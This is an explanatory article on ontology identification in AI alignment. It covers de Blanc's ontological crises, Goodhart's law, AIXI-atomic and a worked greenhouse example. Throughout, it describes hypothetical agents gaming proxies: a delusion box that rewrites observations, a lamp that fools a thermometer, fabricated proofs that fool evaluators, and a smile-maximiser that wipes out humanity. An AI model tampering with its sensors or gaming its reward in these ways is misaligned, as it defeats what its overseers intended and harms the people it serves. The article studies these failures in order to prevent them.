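# Ontology identification: how a change in an agent's world model can turn a good proxy goal into a bad one

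## What is an agent's ontology, and how can a goal depend on it?

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an artificial agent's model of the world correspond to the things its designers care about. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The problem exists because a goal has to refer to something. Someone who wants software to keep a house warm must express "warm" in terms the software contains, such as a sensor reading, a variable in a model of the house, or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. If the software later comes to describe houses in other terms, the goal may lose its meaning, attach to the wrong thing, or become easy to satisfy in a way nobody had considered. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) first defined the problem.

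### World models, ontologies and latent variables

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its *world model* is whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Its *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome. (A *reward function* assigns a number at each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total.) The agent predicts the result of each available action, scores the results, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

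A household thermostat has a target but no world model. It switches the boiler on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that this works only while the mechanisms around the thermostat stay fixed. If the switch were rewired to an air conditioner, the thermostat would chill a cold room. To keep succeeding after such changes, an agent would need to track which mechanism does what. According to a theorem in the survey, for almost all environments of a certain causal type, if an agent does nearly as well as possible after every local change to the environment's mechanisms, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its choices are always optimal, the model is exact. So an agent that performs well across varied conditions seems to have a world model. In current AI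 systems, that model comes from training, and nobody chooses in advance which variables it will contain.

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and variables its world model uses to describe the world. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, notes that computer scientists mean something narrower, the way a particular system represents reality. The ontology of a car's navigation system includes roads, junctions and speed limits, but not trees. Two forecasters who disagree about tomorrow's rain share an ontology, since both have a variable for rain.

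A *latent variable* is one that an agent infers and does not directly observe. For example, air temperature is latent for someone who infers it from the height of the mercury in a thermometer. Most of what people think about is latent. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how human values relate to the world, gives the examples of rocks, trees and cars, which people infer from the light reaching their eyes. It adds that no video of a tree would reveal the exact positions of its atoms. People's values also mostly concern latent variables, as when a parent wants a child to be happy and not just to look happy. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. A boiler's control software may read the pressure directly, while the family upstairs has to guess it. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the difficulty of getting such information out of an AI system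 arises when the variable is latent for the human developers.

### True objectives and proxies

The *true objective* is what the designers want to happen in the world. The *proxy objective* is the measurable or computable stand-in that they build or train the agent to maximise. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) retells a well-known story about the difference. A governor in British India wanted fewer cobras, so he paid a bounty for each dead one. His true objective was fewer cobras, and his proxy was the number of cobra heads delivered. The bounty worked for a while, but then people began to breed cobras for the money. Some of the snakes escaped, and the city had a worse cobra problem than before. The paper suggests reading the governor's mistake as unawareness. On that reading, the breeders' model included the possibility of breeding cobras, but his left it out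 entirely, which is different from judging it unlikely.

*Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy objective so far that the true objective gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. It is an example of Goodhart's law, often worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a student who learns the subject under mild pressure to score well in exams, but may cheat if the pressure is high enough. They also measured how often over-optimisation occurs in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. For each world, they drew a true reward at random, made proxies by blending it with a second random reward,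 and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below a level it had reached earlier, so over-optimisation was common but not inevitable. That figure depends heavily on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems.

### Where designers can write a goal

Suppose designers want an agent to keep a house at 20 degrees. They could define the goal in terms of observations, as keeping the thermometer reading at 20. This goal is clear, and it survives any change in the agent's world model because, as de Blanc points out, the set of possible sensor sequences stays the same when the rest of the ontology changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and maximises a reward signal among its inputs. The weakness is that the reading can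 differ from the air temperature, so the agent could meet the goal by warming the thermometer with a candle instead of heating the house. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to receive camera images of diamonds can show its camera pictures of diamonds, as the article *Ontology identification* notes.

Would a capable agent take that route? Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that it would. Imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let $r$ be the average reward it can expect without the box, where the maximum is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $p$, since the agent collects the full reward if the box is there. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. The box is therefore the better choice whenever

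$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that can earn 0.8 by ordinary means should switch once it is about 83% sure of the box. Exploration can raise this probability, $p$, arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent eventually switches. Hibbard cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. The agent switches because it has learned more about its surroundings, while its goal stays the same.

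Hibbard's remedy is to write the goal over a variable in the world model, here the temperature of the air, whatever the thermometer reads. The idea came from introspection about how a person judges whether the things he or she cares about are going well. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight and silent; Hibbard infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and judges from that mental model, with no dog in view, that they are reasonably happy. An agent can do likewise in two steps. It finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment given its history $h$ of actions and observations. Then it averages utility over the hidden histories $z$ that the model allows:

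$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Suppose the agent has wrapped the thermometer in a heated cloth so that it reads 20 degrees. A goal defined over readings gives full utility. But the agent's model includes the cloth, and might give only a 5% chance that the air itself is at 20 degrees. If utility is 1 at that temperature and 0 otherwise, a goal defined over air temperature gives an expected utility of 0.05. Under this second goal, the agent gains nothing by fooling the sensor and has a reason to keep its model of the house accurate. Hibbard supports this with two worked examples but does not prove it for agents in general.

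The drawback is that the designers must name a variable in a model that does not exist yet. In chess, they can write the whole model beforehand. For the physical world, Hibbard proposes that they supply descriptions, images or recordings for the agent to match against structures in whatever model it learns. He concedes that these may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The variable may also exist in someone's model but not in reality. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts, and asks what an AI should do for them.

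The designers' remaining option is to let a network learn the goal, so that nobody has to define comfort. They could ask residents to rate how comfortable various rooms are, train a network to predict the ratings, and have the agent maximise the network's output, which depends on features the network has learned. Developers of large language models do something similar when they train a reward model on human judgements. But nobody knows quite what the network has learned. According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, most descriptive labels, including "happiness", stand for collections of correlated features rather than anything fundamental. In the rated rooms, comfort might go together with warm air, dry walls and people in shirtsleeves, and the network could rely on any mixture of these. Optimisation makes this worse. Karwowski and colleagues explain that a learned reward can be accurate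 on its training data and still lead to bad behaviour, because an agent that optimises it ends up in situations unlike those in the data.

Inspecting the features would help if people could understand them. De Blanc notes that programmers must understand an ontology to assign utilities by hand, and that they are likely to understand one they designed but much less likely to understand one that an agent learned from experience.

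### New facts, unfamiliar inputs and new variables

A goal over variables or features is vulnerable to changes in the agent's ontology, but much learning doesn't change the ontology. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use a trip to the cinema to distinguish ordinary learning from learning that does. You know that tonight's film is French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. When you hear that it is French, you rule out the two German possibilities, and the French ones keep their relative probabilities. Philosophers call this rule conditionalisation. After learning $A$, your new probability for $B$ is your old $P(B \mid A)$. Your preferences don't need to change, because what you learned doesn't alter what counts as a French comedy.

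An ontology change also differs from *distribution shift*, in which a machine learning system meets inputs drawn from a different distribution from the one it trained on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent that answers questions about the wind using a wind measurement. If the measurement stops tracking the wind, a sufficiently capable agent will stop repeating it and rely instead on the other measurements, or on how often the wind blows. The agent needs no new variables for this, because it already had one for the wind and one for the measurement, and only the relation between them changed.

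An *ontology shift* changes the variables themselves. Back at the cinema, you realise that your French and German are poor, so the difficulty of the dialogue matters. Each of your four possibilities now divides into an easy and a hard version. Or it occurs to you that the film could be a drama, which was not on your list. You can't use conditionalisation in either case, because you had no earlier probability for the new idea. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that you should at least keep the old ratios, so if German was twice as likely as French before, it should still be twice as likely afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson deny that this is a general requirement of rationality. On their account, the new set of possibilities replaces the old one entirely, and even familiar propositions may be related to one another in new ways. The same problem arises for preferences.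 If you had scored thrillers at 1 and comedies at 2, those numbers don't determine a score for dramas.

The history of heat has examples of the main kinds of ontology shift. One kind is *refinement*, in which one variable splits into several. According to the American Physical Society, scientists poorly understood the distinction between heat and temperature before the work of the Scottish chemist Joseph Black. In the lecture excerpts *Joseph Black (1728-1799)*, Black credited the thermometer with a "more distinct notion" of how heat spreads among different bodies. *After chemistry and electricity, heat* recounts that in 1760 he recognised that substances have different capacities for heat, so the same amount of heat warms water and mercury unequally. "Hotter" could now mean either containing more heat or having a higher temperature. A full bath of warm water holds more heat than a cup of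 boiling water but has a lower temperature, so an instruction to make one thing as hot as another became ambiguous.

In *replacement*, the new model no longer contains the old variables. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had abandoned this idea and treated heat as a form of energy. An order to store as much caloric as possible would then have referred to something that didn't exist, though most people would guess what the speaker wanted. The intended meaning is not always so easy to guess. Pärnpuu contrasts cases where a "bridge law" connects the old terms to the new, as in the molecular theory of heat, with cases where no such law exists. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend put the move from Newton to Einstein in the second group, because he thought the meaning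 of "mass" had changed. Other philosophers see more continuity. Hilary Putnam, for example, argued that "gold" kept its meaning as theories of gold developed.

In *extension*, a model gains variables it did not have. Melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, and that heat seemed to early investigators to disappear and reappear later somewhere else. Black accounted for it with a new quantity, latent heat. One could object that heat had merely split into a kind that thermometers detect and a kind they don't, which would make this a refinement. The boundary between extension and refinement is disputed in general. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends a "refinement view", on which becoming aware of a new possibility means making finer distinctions. For example, if you had always reserved some probability for "a film of some other kind", thinking of dramas for the first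 time would only divide that probability.

Scientists made each of these changes because the new description predicted better. Similarly, an agent that understands a house better will often be better at heating it. But a more accurate model might also make the same goal less safe to pursue. The cobra bounty worked until people realized they could collect it by breeding cobras, and Ring and Orseau's agent uses the delusion box only after discovering it.

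## What happens to a goal when its concepts drop out of the model?

In an example from De Blanc, programmers give an agent a model based on classical physics and ask it to hold a region of space at a given temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to write down. Later the agent adopts a quantum model. De Blanc points out that atoms are not clearly defined objects in the quantum picture, and that the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent can still predict what its actions will do, but it can't score the results, because its utility function takes arrangements of atoms as input and the new model doesn't supply any. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan again.

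### Translating the goal

De Blanc proposes letting programmers write the utility function over an ontology they understand, then translating it automatically into whatever ontology the agent adopts. The paper works this out for finite-state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action $x$, a transition matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state from each present one. A single observation matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. In both, each column corresponds to one present state and is a probability distribution.

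Call the old model $O_0$, the new one $O_1$, and the utility function on the old states $U$. De Blanc looks for a function $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones. The direction may seem backwards, but an agent that finds itself in a new state needs to know which old state it amounts to, so that it can look up the old score. The new utility function is $U \circ \phi$, meaning translate first and then score. Since a new state may not match any single old state, $\phi$ returns probabilities, and the new utility is an average:

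$$U'(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i),$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability with which new state $j$ counts as old state $i$.

Any $\phi$ gives the agent some utility function, so the difficulty is choosing a sensible $\phi$. De Blanc asks that $\phi$ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from the labels, $\phi$ should match them up perfectly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. We can expect a near match because both models describe the same reality.

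To measure closeness, de Blanc adds a second function from old states to new ones, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other, a relation computer scientists call bisimulation. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model, apply the old model's transition for some action $x$, and translate the result back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions about observations should also agree.

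The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$. It is zero when the approximation $q$ equals the true distribution $p$, and infinite when $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of functions minimises

$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x \| \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \| A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x \| \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \| A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

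(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. This version follows the paper's verbal description.)

### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tried the method on a small example. An agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

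De Blanc searched for $\phi$ by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, $\phi$ maps the two ends and the cells next to them to their old counterparts with near certainty. The new middle cell has no counterpart, so $\phi$ maps it to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The old utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the new utility is 1 in the fifth cell and 0 in the others, and the agent still walks to the right-hand end. De Blanc thought that stopping one step short might just be defensible, since the corridor is longer than expected, but that any answer besides these two would be counterintuitive.

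The even split doesn't affect this goal, but it would affect others. An agent that had valued the four cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would now value the five at 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which seems reasonable. The translation loses some information. De Blanc says that mapping to the other ontology and back nearly recovers the starting point, but this overstates the recovery for the middle cell, which gets back only 28% of its probability. Most of the rest goes to its neighbours.

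The right-hand end translates cleanly because the agent can see it. If $\phi$ gave only probability $w$ to the new right end being the old right end, the observation term would add a penalty of $-\log w$, which vanishes only at $w = 1$. The observation term doesn't help with goals about things the agent can't see. Suppose both models also include a coin in a sealed box, which the agent can turn over but never look at. Swapping heads and tails throughout either model leaves every transition and observation probability unchanged. The criterion therefore scores mapping heads to heads the same as mapping heads to tails, and an agent that wanted heads could want tails after the translation. This follows from the requirement that labels shouldn't matter.

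De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says the paper is meant to open the subject. The method covers only finite-state models, and the computation becomes intractable for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. De Blanc leaves continuous models, time steps of different lengths and large structured ontologies to others.

In its later report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, expects the bisimulation proposal to fail on a counterexample similar to those that defeat several newer methods. In such cases a mapping can score well by computing what a person would conclude from the observations, without translating what the model represents. ARC adds that this probably wouldn't surprise de Blanc, who never claimed to solve the worst case.

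### The diamond maximiser

Human values are far more complicated than the corridor agent's goal, which fits in four numbers. In *Diamond maximizer*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) set that complexity aside by asking how to write a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer larger than could physically exist. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a history of the universe scores higher the longer its carbon atoms stay bonded this way. If nobody can specify even this agent, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason goals are hard to carry over to a new world model.

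The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* describes an attempt to build the agent from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal among its inputs. AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are all the computer programs that take its actions and return predicted observations and rewards. Simpler programs start with more weight, and programs that predict badly lose it. To make AIXI pursue diamonds instead of reward, someone would have to write a function that takes any of these programs and returns the number of diamonds in the world it describes.

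Nobody knows how to write that function for arbitrary programs. The programmers understand only a program's output, because it has to match the bits from AIXI's webcam. Even if the program contains a model of the world accurate to the atom, they don't know the model's format or where to find it. Arbital gives an extreme case, in which a program predicts well by simulating a large universe where a superintelligent civilisation has evolved and been motivated to forecast AIXI's inputs. To count diamonds, the function would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and decode its thoughts. Even then, it would succeed only if the civilisation had worked out how much diamond there was in AIXI's surroundings.

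An obvious response is to allow only hypotheses that the programmers can read. In one thought experiment, the programmers know about atoms but have not heard of nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build a variant called AIXI-atomic, in which every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms in a fixed format. A carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent also has a known rule for turning simulated light into webcam images, and laws of physics patched to reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far.

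Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. It can't conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, because it has no such hypothesis. But a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence is therefore that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating the quantum world and sending the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic would then maximise diamond in the outer universe that contains this computer. Arbital doesn't describe what that would look like in practice.

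Adding quantum universes to the list of hypotheses wouldn't be enough to fix this. If the utility function still looks for type-6 objects, it will find none in a quantum universe and return the same constant $c$ whatever happens there. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$\sum_{w\ \text{atomic}} P(w)\, U(w, a) + c\, P(\text{quantum}),$$

where $U(w,a)$ is the utility that would result from $a$ in universe $w$. The second term is the same for every action, so it has no effect on the choice. An agent that was 99.9999% sure of quantum physics would decide everything by the remaining one in a million. *Ontology identification* draws the general lesson that giving quantum universes zero probability and giving them constant utility lead to identical behaviour. In either case the agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, which don't exist.

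### Rebinding and carbon-14

A person who loved diamonds would react to nuclear physics differently. They would decide that "carbon atom" had always meant a nucleus with six protons, and keep collecting diamonds. Redefining a goal in the terms of a new ontology is called *rebinding*. Arbital reports that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. That seems slightly too strong, because de Blanc's $\phi$ is a candidate for small finite-state models such as the corridor, though these are much simpler than quantum physics.

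Part of the trouble is that a new ontology can contain distinctions that the old goal didn't cover. Once an agent knows about neutrons, it can see that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons, and the old goal doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's own definition includes it, since it allows any number of neutrons, but AIXI-atomic's programmers could not have written that clause. The choice seems arbitrary for diamonds, but Arbital compares it with one that matters, the moral standing of chimpanzees. Someone who knows only humans and rocks can sort everything into persons and non-persons. If they then learn that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, and redefine "person" in those terms, their definition will also affect whether an animal with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language counts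 as a person, so they will have made a moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

De Blanc's method makes decisions of this kind too. It gives the middle cell of the corridor half the value of each neighbour because of how the agent moves and what it sees, without information about why someone wanted the agent at a particular spot. *Ontology identification* suggests that part of the problem might be separable from questions of value. That part might include how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope.

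The crisis can happen without a revolution in physics. A realistic agent would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings, and consider atoms only when it was doing chemistry. It might change how it models things just to save computation. Programmers might, for example, locate "carbon" inside an agent by showing it diamond and graphite and recording which parts respond. If the agent then reorganises its model to run faster, they have to locate carbon again. According to Arbital, changes like this are likely long before an agent discovers any new physics.

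A critic in the comments under the Arbital article argues that the problem comes from the choice of example. Diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the goal by hand into a fixed model, which everyone agrees won't work. An agent that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same learning process to work out what the word refers to under a new physical theory, and its concept would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. This is a good argument against treating AIXI-atomic as a forecast. But it holds only if the agent learned the right concept to begin with, and the critic accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

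### When the concepts belong to someone else

An ontology mismatch can also exist between a person's model and an AI's, even before either of them learns anything new. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* examines this case. Wentworth represents the person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world, whose utility is a function of latent variables in that model. To help this person, an AI must find out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in its own model or in the world. ARC regards this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification.

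The essay argues that the AI must either adopt the person's model, which would make its predictions as bad as the person's, or keep its own, in which case the inputs to the person's utility function may be undefined. Asking the person to rank possible actions doesn't avoid this choice, because some actions won't fit into the person's model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Asking the person to rank pictures of possible worlds can mislead the AI. People would rank a world low if its pictures showed mass graves, but most worlds with a hidden genocide would produce no such pictures, so the AI might conclude that people mainly want mass killings kept out of the news.

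Watching what people do isn't enough either. A comment under the essay gives the reason in a few lines of algebra. Let $X$ be the latent variables, $O$ the person's observations and $A$ the person's actions. Define a second utility function by averaging out the latent variables:

$$u'(O, A) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid O, A\,].$$

A person who maximises $u'$ makes exactly the same choices as one who maximises $u$. Suppose one person wants a distant friend to be well, and another values only cheerful letters from the friend, but gives each letter exactly the weight it deserves as evidence that the friend is well. We couldn't tell the two people apart from any record of their behaviour. But an AI that knows ways to produce cheerful letters that neither person has imagined could act differently depending on which of the two goals it had.

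Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is the happiness of ghosts, and Pärnpuu's is the goal of finding one's sister when one has no sister. Pärnpuu treats such "warrantless goals" as a separate difficulty, and argues that ontology identification covers several problems that need different tools. Trees are a more hopeful case, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree yields information about others, so the concept tracks a pattern that exists outside people's heads.

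Ghosts arguably pose no problem, since an AI that wants them to be happy has nothing to do if there aren't any. A harder case, from the discussion under the essay, is a society that justifies almost all of its morality by the happiness of its ancestors and then learns that the ancestors are not around to be happy. Its members might keep the same values on other grounds, drop everything that depended on the ancestors, or drop only the rules that ancestor worship had distorted. Their old utility function doesn't determine which of these is right.

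Abram Demski, whose posts gave Wentworth the name for the problem, argues that nobody should impose a solution from outside. People have their own preferences about how to handle a mismatch, and they have experience with it because they revise their own ontologies all the time. Demski also thinks that an AI needs to learn people's prior beliefs as well as their utilities. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, people who don't trust that belief can't trust its plans, even if it has their values exactly right. Demski means the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, rather than their current ones, so people could still trust a machine's judgement over their own, as a patient may trust a doctor's.

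A commenter in the same thread agrees that people's preferences must settle the cases where no correspondence exists, but expects a general method for finding correspondences to work most of the time and to report an error when it doesn't. A reviewer of the essay asks how, under Demski's proposal, an AI with the same values and prior as a person could ever do better than that person. The reviewer answers that the AI has different senses and actions, including the use of a programmable computer, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

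### Could an agent keep its ontology for ever?

In an early online discussion of how ontological crises might go wrong, a commenter objected that they can't happen to the kind of agent being discussed, whose designers specify its prior and utility function in the same ontology. The commenter argued that such an agent would never abandon its ontology, though they doubted that anyone would build an AI that way. When it met surprising evidence, it would either become more and more confused or build an explanation from the concepts it already had. In both cases its utility function would still apply unchanged, so it wouldn't need to be translated into a new ontology.

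AIXI-atomic is such an agent, and it behaves as the commenter predicts. It never meets a state it can't score. When it encounters quantum phenomena, it explains them with a computer made of classical atoms and goes on counting type-6 objects. The commenter is therefore right that a fixed ontology prevents the goal from becoming undefined. But, as the commenter concedes, a utility function written by people may still stop corresponding to reality in the way they intended. An undefined goal might at least halt the agent or raise an alarm, whereas AIXI-atomic has no internal sign that anything has gone wrong.

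The review of Wentworth's essay defends a more flexible kind of fixed ontology. The agent's designers would start with a coarse model that includes the things the reward depends on but leaves much of their behaviour open. Each hypothesis the agent considers would be a more detailed model with a map back to the coarse one, and a detailed state would get the reward of the coarse state it maps to. This has the same form as de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, but each hypothesis comes with its own $\phi$, so the agent doesn't have to construct one after a crisis.

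For diamonds, the coarse model might specify that carbon forms certain bonds but not what carbon is made of. Nuclear physics could then fill in the details by mapping six-proton nuclei to carbon, and the agent would not need a giant computer. If the model specifies too much, as AIXI-atomic's does, the true physics won't fit and the agent is back to simulations inside simulations. But several maps may fit the same observations and assign different rewards if the model specifies too little, and the review leaves open what an agent could be guaranteed to learn then.

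## How can a better world model make a proxy easier to exploit?

A goal can keep its meaning when an agent's world model changes and still start to produce worse results. Suppose a grower has an agent run a greenhouse and rewards it whenever the thermometer on the wall reads between 18 and 24 degrees. The reading is a proxy for what the grower wants, which is warm air around the plants, and it stays well defined whatever the agent learns about physics.

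### The lamp in the greenhouse

The agent's first model has a single variable, "temperature", which determines both how warm the plants are and what the thermometer shows. Under this model, the chance of a reading in range is 0.60 if the agent does nothing, 0.90 if it runs the heater, and 0.95 if it runs the heater and closes the shutters. The agent can also aim a small lamp at the thermometer, but the model's estimate for this plan is also 0.60, because the lamp is far too weak to warm a greenhouse. The agent therefore runs the heater and closes the shutters.

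Later the agent learns a more accurate model, with separate variables for the air temperature and the sensor temperature. The two are equal under the first three plans, but the lamp can keep the sensor in range even when the air is cold.

| Plan | First model: "temperature" in range | Better model: reading in range | Better model: air in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
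| Heater | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Heater and shutters | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lamp on thermometer | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The agent switches to the lamp. The proxy rises from 0.95 to 1.00, and the true result falls from 0.95 to 0.60. Neither the reward nor the list of plans has changed. The better model is right about the plants too, since it predicts that the air will be in range only 60% of the time. But the reward doesn't depend on the air, so this prediction doesn't affect the agent's choice.

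The first model's mistake about the lamp protected the plants. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that would earn more reward in the real environment. With the thermometer reading as the reward, the first greenhouse model fits this definition, because it ranks the heater above the lamp. This would normally count as a defect, but correcting it here leaves the grower worse off.

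The agent could also have started using the lamp without any new variable. If it had tried the lamp once and seen the reading jump, it could have concluded that the lamp raises "the temperature", and it would have switched to the lamp while wrongly believing that the plants were warm. That would be a change of belief, not an ontology shift. With separate variables, the agent can work out the lamp's effect in advance from what it knows about light and small objects, so the grower might see no trial of the lamp before the agent adopts it.

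### If the goal refers to "temperature"

The grower might instead follow Hibbard's advice and define the goal in terms of the model's "temperature" variable, rewarding the agent when that variable is in range. Once the variable splits into the air's temperature and the sensor's, someone has to choose which one the goal refers to. All the past data come from days when nobody used the lamp and the two temperatures agreed, so both choices fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

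The agent could hedge. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to the sensor and $1-w$ the weight it gives to the air. The heater and shutters score 0.95 under either rebinding, while the lamp scores

$$0.60(1-w) + 1.00w = 0.60 + 0.40w.$$

The lamp is the better choice only if $w$ is above 0.875, so an agent that is truly unsure will keep the heater on. But a translation method might not leave the agent unsure. For example, if the thermometer is noiseless, de Blanc's penalty for mismatched observations rules out binding purely to the air, because a state with cold air and a warm sensor would map to an old state in which a warm reading was impossible.

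### How the gap opens

We can describe both versions of the example in the same terms. Let $\phi$ be the map from new states to old ones, as in de Blanc's method, and let $U$ be the score that the designers gave to the old states. The proxy is then $U \circ \phi$. Let $V$ be the true value of each new state. For any plan $\pi$, define the gap as the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value, with both expectations taken under the more accurate model:

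$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\,U(\phi(s)) \mid \pi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,V(s) \mid \pi\,].$$

When an agent changes plans, the change in true value equals the change in the proxy minus the change in the gap, so a switch that raises the proxy lowers the true value exactly when it raises the gap by more than it raises the proxy. In the greenhouse, the gap is 0 for the heater and shutters and 0.40 for the lamp. Switching to the lamp raises the proxy by 0.05 and the gap by 0.40, which changes the true value by $0.05 - 0.40 = -0.35$.

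One way for a new model to bring about such a switch is to make the effects of a plan predictable, as with the lamp. The article *context disaster* calls a closely related pattern "more options, more problems". Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy by the AI's own utility function among those it can understand early on, and $\pi_2$ the best among the wider set it understands later. Measure true value so that never running the AI scores zero. The pattern occurs when

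$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0.$$

The article's example is an AI whose utility function counts smiles. At first its best option is to make people happy. Once it develops molecular nanotechnology, it can produce smiles far more efficiently by making tiny smiley faces, and it wipes out humanity in the process. The greenhouse case is much milder, because under the lamp the air is in range as often as it would be with no agent.

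The grower could remove the lamp, but the agent might then wrap the thermometer in something warm. According to *context disaster*, designers who fix the failures they can see in a narrow set of policies tend to miss other failures in a wider set.

A new model can also split an old state into several that differ in true value but get the same proxy score. Suppose the agent learns that warm air collects near the roof. It replaces its single variable for air temperature with two, one for the upper air, where the thermometer hangs, and one for the air near the floor, where the seedlings are. The agent can now plan to warm the whole greenhouse or only the upper half. Both plans give the same thermometer reading, so if fuel costs anything, the agent will heat only the upper half and leave the seedlings cold.

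Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same weakness in the training of language models. An evaluator may give the same score to a valid proof and to a fabricated argument. Their hypothesis, meant to unify many reported failures, is that training pushes models into these blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. The same reason seems to explain the cold floor.

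*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of cases where everything people value competes for the same resources. In the model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of each, but the proxy includes only $J$ of them. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could give up some of it to get more of an attribute in the proxy.

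One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts. No amount can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the optimiser raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, it first reaches 5 units of everything, for a total of 20. But it continues until it has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1, which is less than it started with.

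Losses can be far larger than this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising a proxy can push true value below any given level if two conditions hold. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough.

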